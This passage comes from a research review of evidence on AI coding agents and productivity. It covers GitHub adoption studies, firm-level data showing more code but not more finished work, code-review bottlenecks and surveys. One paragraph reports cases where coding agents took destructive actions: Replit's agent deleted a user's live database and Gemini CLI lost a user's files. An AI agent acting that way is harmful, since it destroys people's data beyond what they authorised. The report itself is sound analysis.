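Success rates rose in both groups over the seven months, and the gap between them stayed at five points. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Better models, more practice and a changing mix of users could each have contributed, but the study doesn't show how much. Anthropic suggests tracking experts' advantage in future data, since a decline would mean that models were beginning to supply the judgement that people now bring.

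Experienced workers also seem more aware of what the models lack. In the *Cadences* survey, people with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do on its own about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. They most often named judgement, context and dealing with people as the models' weaknesses.

### Skill in questioning and checking a model

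Someone can know a subject well and still be poor at getting useful answers from a model. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) call the ability to get useful answers AI interaction competence, and define it as skill in asking precise questions, filtering and verifying the answers, and refining the request in response. Their experiment involved 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly in engineering, who spent at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use textbooks, videos, other people or anything else except language models.

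The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the group without AI averaged 48%, a relative gain of about 17%. Twenty people dropped out of the group without AI and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, so the two groups that sat the exam were no longer fully random.

The gain did not differ clearly with students' grades or their scores on a test beforehand. It was larger for students with more interaction competence, and beginners in the subject gained much more if they had this skill. In the Claude Code study, by contrast, knowledge of the task mattered a great deal. The results may differ because the students were trying to learn something new, while the Claude Code users were trying to finish a job, and knowing what the result should look like is a large part of that work. However, an exploratory analysis of the students found no obvious benefit from ChatGPT for those who began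 with the least knowledge, which is closer to the Claude Code result.

Anand and Idan randomly assigned access to AI, but not skill in using it, so the skilled students may have gained more because they were more careful or curious. The subject makes the cause harder to identify, since someone who knows how to get good answers from a language model probably knows something about how these models work. It is also unclear how the paper measured the skill, because it lists interaction competence among students' self-assessments but later describes it as inferred from their behaviour.

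Two variations on the experiment give more direct evidence about learning, because Anand and Idan assigned them at random among the beginners who had ChatGPT. One group studied for four hours a day instead of three and scored 37%, compared with 38% for beginners without the extra time. The extra time was only three hours in total, too little to rule out an effect of longer practice. Another group received a list of the essential topics in a recommended order and averaged 45%. Their scores also varied less, and the students with the weakest interaction skills benefited most. Neither the higher average nor the difference by skill was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the evidence for the guide is only suggestive.

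Students also misjudged whether ChatGPT suited them. Their preference for studying with language models correlated only weakly (0.26) with how competently they interacted with them, and some of the keenest students were among the least skilled. Enthusiasm is therefore an unreliable guide to who will use AI well, so firms that choose volunteers for their first trials may not get the most skilled users.

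Anand and Idan recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes in prompting and checking, but their experiment didn't test any. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested similar training on professional software developers, who wrote prompts before and after an hour with an AI tutor. Their average score for prompt quality rose 14%, from about 63 to 72, with individual results ranging from no change to a 38% gain. Years of programming experience had almost no correlation with the starting score (0.11), which supports the idea that directing a model is a separate skill from programming. Before the training, developers usually made their intention clear but left out constraints, unusual cases and background that the model needed.

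The gain is large for one hour, but the test scored prompts with the same language model and instructions that the tutor used to evaluate them. Part of the gain may therefore come from developers learning what that model scores highly. The scores also measure the prompts, not the code that a model would write from them.

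## From code written to software released: 100,000 GitHub developers

GitHub keeps a public record of the code programmers share and the finished versions they publish. Researchers have used this record to estimate how many projects use coding agents and how much of the extra code ends up in software that people can install.

### Traces of coding agents

Coding agents often leave traces in the projects they work on. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md and by default signs each commit (a saved bundle of changes) as a co-author. For *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compiled nearly 200 such traces for 63 agents, including file names, co-author names and pull request labels. In February 2026 they searched for these traces in 128,018 projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. To check the method, two researchers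 examined about 400 flagged items of each type (files, commits and pull requests) and found that at most about 1% were clear false alarms.

The search found agent files, or a setting that hides them, in 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 had neither but had commits or pull requests by an agent. The two groups make up 22.2% of the sample.

The higher estimate, 28.7%, adds projects that use agents but leave no trace of them. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. Robbes and colleagues assumed that the search for commits finds the same share of agent users among projects without files, and dividing 12,951 by 0.61 gives about 21,200 projects that use agents but have no agent files. The true figure would be higher if people who keep agent files out of their projects also tend to turn off the signatures, and lower if some projects with agent files tried an agent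 once and stopped.

The same team had estimated 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025 in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and Robbes and colleagues later published a count for the end of May 2026:

| Date | Projects with coding agents |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15–19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 22–29% |
| End of May 2026 | 32–38% |

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a newer count limited to popular projects, checked 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on 16 October 2026 and analysed instruction files from 5,998 of them, or about 26%. It looked for only two file names and ignored commits, so the true share of projects using coding agents is probably well above 26%. Counts also depend heavily on the search method. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), searching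 only for agents' own GitHub accounts would undercount Claude Code by a factor of 30.

Agent use is much more common in young projects. In February, 26% of the youngest tenth of projects had agent files, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as "already ubiquitous" among newly created projects, a large proportion of which were written almost entirely by agents. Established projects use agents less heavily. Among projects where Robbes and colleagues could see agent commits, these made up about 7% of the median project's commits since adoption.

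### Comparing adopters with developers a year earlier

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first was autocomplete, such as GitHub Copilot in 2022. The second was supervised agents, such as Claude Code, which edit files while the developer watches and approves. The third was autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, which can work on a task alone and return a pull request.

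To find out when each developer started using AI tools, the economists used confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, for Copilot's autocomplete and its supervised agent. For the other tools, they used public traces, such as a developer's first change to a CLAUDE.md file. They included only developers who had made a commit at least 11 weeks before adopting, which excludes accounts that people opened only to try an agent.

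They then matched each adopter with a developer from one year earlier. Someone who first used Codex on 10 June 2025 would be paired with someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024, had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks, and never visibly adopted any of the tools. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same year would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately, and active developers who still avoided AI in 2025 may have been unusual. Matching by date also removes the effect of holidays and other seasonal changes.

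The researchers measured each person's output relative to their own average before adoption. If an adopter goes from 3 commits a week to 6 while the matched developer goes from 3 to 2.7, their ratios are 2.0 and 0.9, and the estimated effect is the difference, 110%. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people often produce an unusual amount of code in the first weeks while they try out a tool.

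Before adoption, output in the two groups moved in parallel. The estimate for autocomplete, 36% more commits, is also not far from the roughly 26% gain in earlier field experiments. As a further check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer). By weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher among new GitHub Pro subscribers, which could easily be chance, and 23% higher among new Docker users. Supervised agents raised commits by 109%. Even if the whole Docker effect came from people adopting new tools during busy periods, 86 percentage points of the agents' effect would remain.

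This check is much less reassuring for autocomplete. New Docker users published 12% more releases and opened 22% more pull requests, compared with 10% and 11% for autocomplete users. Some of the increase that the method attributes to autocomplete may therefore come from a busy period.

### From lines of code to releases

The gains shrink at each step towards finished software. A release is a packaged version of a project with its own version number, usually meant for people to install.

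| Change in weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | About +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | About +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | About +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | About +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | About +30% |

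The paper's headline figures for commits (40%, 140% and 180%) are running totals across the three generations of tools. They add up estimates from different groups of people, and nobody measured one group that adopted all three in turn. The total for releases includes nothing from autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

Agents tend to write longer code than people do, which inflates line counts. Splitting the same work into smaller commits would also inflate commit counts, but the average commit did not get smaller after adoption.

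The gains also varied widely between developers. With supervised agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. These percentages give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In a separate calculation for each tenth of developers, the busiest tenth made 12% more commits, and the tenth who had published the most releases published no more than before. Busy developers write a large share of all code, so total output probably rose much less than the averages suggest.

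Part of the drop between commits and releases may come from how the researchers counted releases. Each week, they counted how many of the projects a developer had recently worked on published a release. If one of a project's ten equally productive contributors doubles their output, the project's output rises by only 10%. The gain in releases would therefore look smaller than the gain in commits even if nothing delayed the work in between.

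### More apps, but no more use of them

The extra activity also shows in GitHub's totals. By early 2026, more than 5% of all public commits carried Claude Code's signature. The monthly number of accepted pull requests had risen well above its 2019 to 2024 trend, and the number of new projects had risen by less.

To find out whether more software was reaching users, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from four marketplaces. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000 in spring 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though this growth began before agents became common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

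Total use of new apps did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or downloads (on Google Play and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals were roughly stable for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

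Many of the additional apps may be poor, or they may be good but hard to find, since people have limited time to look for new apps. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. The evidence isn't strong enough to support Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the new apps brought consumers little benefit. An app that a shop owner builds to manage her own stock may have a single user and still save her hours a week. The figures also leave out improvements to existing apps, as well as software that companies write for their own use.

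### The weak-link formula

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the step that improves least limits the whole process. At each stage, from files to releases, developers combine the output of the previous stage with their own work, such as reviewing and testing. Autocomplete speeds up only code writing, so the later stages limit the overall gain.

How strongly they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. If the elasticity is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher it is, the more easily one can replace the other. The researchers' estimate is 0.25, which is close to the case of the shoes. For a single stage that gives equal weight to both inputs, the formula is

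Y = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where X is AI-assisted work, H is human work and Y is output, all equal to 1 before AI. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25.

| AI-assisted work (X) | Human work (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.36 |

The 180% rise in commits corresponds to an X of 2.8, which raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise output by no more than 26%. Once X is 2.8, another 10% of AI-assisted work adds 0.4% to output, while another 10% of human work adds about 9.5%, compared with 4.5% before AI.

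The researchers' own version has five such stages between lines of code and releases. They chose the elasticity and the weights (0.75 for the previous stage and 0.25 for human work) to fit the results for autocomplete. With these values, the measured 228% rise in lines of code raises releases by about 9.1%, close to the observed 10%. Even an unlimited increase in code would raise releases by only 9.5%.

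Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. If the formula is right, they must also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the numbers of files, commits and pull requests, which all rose much more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code. They expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as agents do more of the later work.

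The elasticity estimate of 0.25 is fragile, and the researchers call the exercise suggestive. It rests on the autocomplete results, which are hard to distinguish from those for Docker. The gains of new Docker users also shrank, from 183% for lines of code to 12% for releases, even though no AI was involved. The limit on output gains is also very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited AI-assisted work could raise output by at most 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, 100% at 0.5 and 700% at 0.75.

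The formula also assumes that people don't change how they divide their time. Suppose a developer splits her time equally between the two kinds of work, and AI makes her 2.8 times as productive at the first. If she can move hours freely, the best split under the formula is about 32% on AI-assisted work and 68% on the rest, which raises her output by 52%, compared with 24% if she keeps the equal split. With unlimited AI-assisted work, she could spend nearly all her time on the rest, and her output would reach 2.5 times its original level instead of 1.26 times.

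Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommends smaller teams, and moving resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. These changes wouldn't require a better model, so firms could keep making them during a pause in AI development. But people can't move so freely between tasks, since a good programmer may be a poor reviewer.

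### Model launches or months of practice

Developers who had used Claude Code for longer gained more from it, though the rise was not steady. They made 186% more commits in weeks 1 to 10, 140% more in weeks 11 to 20 and 199% more in weeks 21 to 30. To separate the effect of practice from that of better models, Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who had started within three weeks of a tool's release, so everyone in the group had practised for almost the same time when each new model came out.

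Among these early users of Claude Code, the gain fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's newest top models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, who started in mid-2022, showed no such rise. As far as the researchers know, the model behind autocomplete did not change until February 2023. The researchers conclude that better models, rather than practice, drove most of the growth in the gains from agents.

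For about half a year, these developers used autocomplete with a nearly unchanged model, and their gain did not grow. This is fairly strong evidence that individuals don't keep producing more through months of practice with the same tool. But autocomplete users have little to learn beyond which suggestions to accept, so the result may not apply to agents. And because the study measured commits, it would miss developers who learned to do the same work faster or with fewer mistakes.

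The evidence about agents is weaker. The researchers chose people who all started at about the same time, so practice and calendar time increased together, and only the timing of the jump suggests that the model caused it. Opus 4.1 brought no visible rise, so the argument depends mostly on a single jump at the end of 2025. At the company He and colleagues studied, a fake release date showed as large an effect as the real ones, and the same check would be useful here.

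Practice may also have made the jump larger. Jahani and colleagues' formula multiplies a user's skill by the model's capacity, so people who had spent months learning to direct Claude Code could have gained more from Opus 4.5 than beginners. Comparing these experienced users with people who started in December 2025 would test this, since both groups had the same model. If the newcomers caught up within a few weeks, practice would matter little.

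Some early learning may be hidden as well. Activity jumps when people adopt almost any new tool, then falls back as the excitement fades. With GitHub Pro and Docker, this took about five weeks. If people become more skilled with an agent during the same weeks, the fall in activity would hide it. The customer-support workers made most of their gains in the first two months, so much of the learning probably happens then.

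Other evidence also suggests that stronger models led people to use agents more. Demirer and colleagues cite research on the code editor Cursor, whose users sent 44% more messages to its agent each week after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out, with the largest increase on complex tasks. Robbes and colleagues found that the number of projects adopting agents grew more slowly in autumn 2025, then sped up sharply at the start of 2026, shortly after these releases. If models were the main cause, the gains of people who already used agents would probably level off within months of a pause beginning.

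### Private code, self-selected users and quality

The study covers only public projects. GitHub's internal data for November 2025 show that the researchers' method identified 24% of the people who used autonomous agents, because the others used them only in private projects. Among the people it identified, 73% of agent use was public, so the data cover most of what they did with agents. The data contain little information about the other three quarters, many of whom probably write code for an employer, under stricter rules on review and release.

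Developers also chose whether and when to adopt the tools. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and 29% more releases, while users of Copilot's supervised agent made 43% more commits and hardly any more releases. Claude Code may be a better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled programmers, and the study can't separate these explanations.

METR's first trial, which avoided this problem by assigning tasks at random, found a 19% slowdown. The results may still be consistent, because the number of commits also rises when people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR's trial also ended before most people in the GitHub study had started using agents.

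*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found much smaller gains from coding agents in projects where developers already used AI. It compared projects that began accepting pull requests from agents with similar projects that did not. Where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and added lines of code by 77%. Where developers had already used an AI code editor, commits rose by only 3% and added lines fell by 6%. This last group had only 117 projects, so a rise in commits of about 20% would also fit the data. But if a second AI tool usually adds little to the first, then adding up the effects of three generations of AI tools, as Demirer and colleagues do, overstates the total.

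Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. Agarwal and colleagues used software that scans code for likely faults and for logic that is hard to follow. After projects adopted agents, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Complexity rose whether or not a project was new to AI. Some of these measures already differed between the two sets of projects before adoption, so agents may not have caused the whole increase. Complex code takes longer to change safely, and maintainers would do much of that extra work after the 30 weeks that the main estimates cover.

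## AI coding tools inside 718 software firms

Public GitHub projects don't include most of the code that people write for their employers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed private work at 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Like Demirer and colleagues, they found that agents increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished work. Their records also cover code review, which comes between writing code and finishing the work.

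### How the study works

The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. They cover about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. An event might be a commit, a meeting, or the closing of a task in Jira, a task-tracking program. The company also collects usage data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review the science.

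Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted early with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a company takes to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small pilot before buying a tool. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. A well-run engineering department might still finish them sooner and also improve faster for other reasons.

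The adoption dates are imperfect. In an earlier post about the Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If programmers were already using AI through personal accounts, comparing the firm before and after that date would understate how much adoption changed it.

### More code, but not clearly more finished work

The study separates assistants (autocomplete and chat tools) from agents.

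| Change after the firm adopted | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Jira issues finished (single tasks) | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Jira epics finished (whole projects or features) | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

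The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work from agents. A rise of 8%, which many firms would welcome, would fit the data. But even a 12% rise would be only about half as large as the increase in pull requests and 40% as large as the increase in lines of code.

The gains in code are much smaller than those on GitHub, where supervised agents raised commits by 109%. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started using an agent, while Chen and Stratton measured everyone at a firm that had adopted one. For example, if half of a firm's programmers used agents and wrote 60% more code, the firm's total would rise by 30%.

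Comparing users with non-users can exaggerate the gains even more. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani cites figures from GitClear, which sells code analysis. Daily AI users wrote about four times as much code as non-users, but they were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. GitClear's Bill Harding says some of that 12% reflects stronger programmers choosing to use AI.

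Counting finished issues would understate the gain if teams began putting more work into each one. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change after adoption. This check could miss improvements in the quality of the work. Jellyfish suggests that teams may have spent the time they saved on testing, more thorough reviews and cleaning up old code. That would be a benefit, but Jellyfish sells tools to firms investing in AI, so it has an interest in finding one.

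### How code review uses up the gain

When a programmer submits a pull request, a colleague reviews the code and either approves it for merging into the main code or sends it back for changes and another review. After firms adopted agents, the average time from submission to merging rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back nearly doubled, and comments per request rose by 35%.

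If a firm submits 100 pull requests a week and each stays open for 7.03 days, about 100 are open at any moment. If submissions rise by 23% and each stays open for 10.48 days, about 184 are open. Programmers then have to remember more unfinished work, and two changes to the same file are more likely to conflict.

The longer queue alone can't explain why finished tasks hardly rose. If 123 requests enter and leave the queue each week instead of 100, the firm still merges 23% more of them, each about three and a half days later than before. A more likely cause is that each task now takes more pull requests, because some of the new ones correct earlier ones. Reviewing also takes time away from other work. In a team of ten that submits 50 requests a week and spends an hour reviewing each, review takes 50 of the team's 400 hours. If requests rise by 23% and review time per request rises as much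 as comments did, review takes 83 hours. That is 33 more than before, or most of one person's week.

Firms responded by moving people into review, and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used AI for some review, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the comments, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI can change both the quantity and quality of the code people write. If the extra code is worse, each request takes longer to review, and the review bottleneck tightens even if the number of reviewers grows as fast as the number of requests. A senior engineer they interviewed said that a team has only one bottleneck at a time, and that faster coding moves it elsewhere.

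The evidence for this explanation, that review slowed while output stayed flat, is strong but indirect. Some firms may have been waiting for design decisions, which Jellyfish lists among the causes of delivery delays. Others may not have had more features worth building. Comparing firms that expanded review capacity with similar firms that didn't would help show how much of the loss comes from review.

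### Employment

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in jobs. They counted all employees from LinkedIn profiles and engineers from activity in Jellyfish. The estimates for the effect of agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. They are therefore consistent with a firm cutting 13 of its 100 engineers because of agents.

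Like the Danish study, the comparison would also miss hiring cuts that firms made because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes work by Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Most of the difference came from slower hiring rather than layoffs.

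### Does the bottleneck ease with time?

If firms learn to use agents well, review should speed up and finished work should rise in the months after adoption. A single average for the whole period after adoption would hide such a trend. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) ("Agents increasingly replace programmers and software developers"), Chen and Stratton think much of the review bottleneck could disappear if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking, but their data don't yet show this. By the end of the study, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, which left few firms for comparison, and many were still working out how to use agents.

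The bottleneck may have got worse as tools became more powerful. In January 2026, Jellyfish wrote about an early version of the paper, saying that code quality did not seem to be suffering and that pull requests were moving faster in its own data. The August version found longer reviews and more corrections with agents. The early version probably reflected the use of assistants, which produce less code for people to check.

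The software company in He and colleagues' study is the best available case of a firm adapting month by month. It reached its target of doubling pull requests per developer after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. About half of all requests continued to get a human approval without a comment. After allowing for author, month and size, AI-written requests took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merging. The queue for detailed reviews never returned to its earlier speed.

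Whether this counts as learning depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes after AI adoption, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are reassuring about sudden failures, but they don't cover security flaws that nobody has found yet or code that becomes harder to change over several years. He and colleagues also had no data on finished tasks, so the company's doubling of pull requests doesn't contradict the flat output in Chen and Stratton's firms.

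### What organisations would have to learn

*Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* ("AI coding agents produce more code") reports that Chen and Stratton recommend investing in review capacity instead of only producing more code. At Meta, the average change submitted by programmers roughly doubled in length in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of agents. The company has tried to save reviewers' time by deciding which changes need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that checks who or what wrote a change, excludes ineligible types, applies fixed rules and uses machine learning to estimate the risk of failure. A language model then reviews the code, and automatic checks run before the change is merged.

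The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These changes were later undone a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in live services) a fiftieth as often. The system handles only changes that Meta already considers low-risk, so those figures are weak evidence of how good the automated reviewer is. A firm can use its own record of failures to learn which changes are safe to approve automatically, without a better language model.

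Firms also have to decide where to use agents and who should use them. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so their age may not explain the difference. Managers' output rose by 86%, the most of any group, probably because many had written little code before. This extra output can create work for others. Scientific American reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found engineers helping to finish software that colleagues had partly built with AI.

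An agent that can run commands can also destroy data, so firms have to decide what it is allowed to access. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, on the ninth day of a 12-day experiment. Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, lost a product manager's files while trying to move them into a folder that did not exist. Backups and a separate test copy of the database would have limited the damage in both cases. Tight permissions require more supervision, because someone has to keep watching an agent that asks before every command.

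AI spending grew quickly at several companies in 2026. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, and Accenture asked its staff to stop using AI for basic tasks as costs soared, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. Accenture's request is less strict than a fixed spending cap, and it spares the uses that are likely to be worth the most, if staff can tell which those are. The company that He and colleagues describe set no limit for each user, and its spending grew much faster than its output of pull requests. To judge whether the spending is worthwhile, a firm has to compare it with finished work, which is much harder to count than tokens.

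Finding good uses for AI is a skill. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, firms that received information about how others had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it than firms that did not, mostly in product development and strategy. The researchers assigned the information and not a different model, so the extra uses came from knowing what was possible. However, the number of uses measures how much a firm uses AI, and a firm can find many uses that aren't worth the cost.

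### What company surveys add

In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of large companies were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. About two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling up its use of coding agents. But only 37% of all respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings, the same share as in 2025. About 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, and about 20% said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of it.

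The 40% and the 37% describe different groups, so together they can't show what share of firms with agents earned more. The earnings question also covers any positive effect, so a company where AI added 1% to profits last year and 5% this year counts the same both times. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and many respondents may have only a rough idea of what AI adds to profits.

Baslandze and colleagues, who don't sell AI products, surveyed 734 executives and also found that adoption was wide but shallow, with most companies paying for subscriptions and investing little in equipment. They think part of the gap between productivity and revenue exists because revenue takes time to catch up, as with earlier technologies. If so, earnings could rise for some time after firms stop getting new models.

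Atlassian, which makes Jira, found that the share of developers who say AI saves them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% said their work had noticeably less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

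The savings may really have shrunk because developers now spend more time checking code. That would fit the longer reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, but a fall this large is surprising in a year when coding agents improved so much.

The mix of respondents may also have changed. The overall share would fall to 26% if, for example, two thirds of respondents were new to AI and only 5% of them saved ten hours, while the share among the rest stayed at last year's 68%. He and colleagues cite a Google survey that put AI use among developers at 90% in 2025, so there were probably too few newcomers to explain most of the fall, unless Atlassian surveyed a very different group.

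The most likely explanation is that last year's answers were too high. If 68% of developers each saved ten hours, the average saving would be at least 6.8 hours, or 17% of a 40-hour week. Spending that time on equally productive work would raise output by about 20%, well above the 12% that Chen and Stratton rule out. If 26% of developers saved ten hours, the same calculation gives about 7%, which is within their range. Developers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much time AI saved them. With more experience, people may have become better at judging the time saved, or started comparing this year's tools with last year's instead of with working by hand.

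In a GitLab survey of 1,528 people who build and run software, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and checking it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* GitLab sells software for testing and releasing code, so it would benefit if companies spent more on reviewing and checking, but the Jellyfish records support the same conclusion without relying on opinions.

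### The programmers who build the tools

Some of the heaviest users of coding agents work at the companies that make them. ITPro reports that researchers at OpenAI use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000 worth. At He and colleagues' company, the average developer used $856 worth of Claude Code in a month.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gave each merged pull request to three language models and asked them how long an experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the median of the three estimates, divided those hours among the days the contributor worked on the request, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

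| Quarter | Days with work | At least 12 hours' worth of work | At least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By spring 2026, on one working day in twelve, an engineer produced more than they could have by hand in 24 hours. Nearly all of the growth came after December 2025. The pattern doesn't look like steady learning, which should also have raised the figures between summer and autumn 2025. However, new contributors or a change in the kind of work could have affected any quarter's figures.

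The absolute figures are much less certain than the trend. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates are twice the true figures, the 8.2% of days with "at least 24 hours" of work had at least 12. Epoch calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

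Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more research this represents. His estimate is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. In his simplest version,

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the increase in the value of everything they produce. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. Eight times as much code gives less than three times as much research because reading, thinking and designing experiments haven't sped up in this version.

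Kwa then changed the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Half of working time on coding, all code equally useful | 2.83 times |
| The same, but code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other | 2.75 to 2.91 times |
| AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function | 1.84 to 2.08 times |

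Within the range Kwa considers plausible, the result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. The weak-link model of Demirer and colleagues uses an elasticity of 0.25, which is outside that range. Kwa calculates that even at 0.3, AI would have to make coding 114 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which he considers implausible. Both estimates may be reasonable, because Demirer and colleagues studied the stages between writing and releasing software and kept people's division of time fixed, while Kwa assumes researchers can move their hours to wherever they are most useful.

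The length of AI-written code is the largest source of uncertainty. The figure of 1.83 comes from ten developers in METR's first trial, and the true value could be between 1.22 and 2.57. Researchers may also have agents write code they would never have written by hand, such as code for a diagram of all the tasks in a project, and each line of it counts as much as a line that improves a model. Allowing for these problems, Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times.

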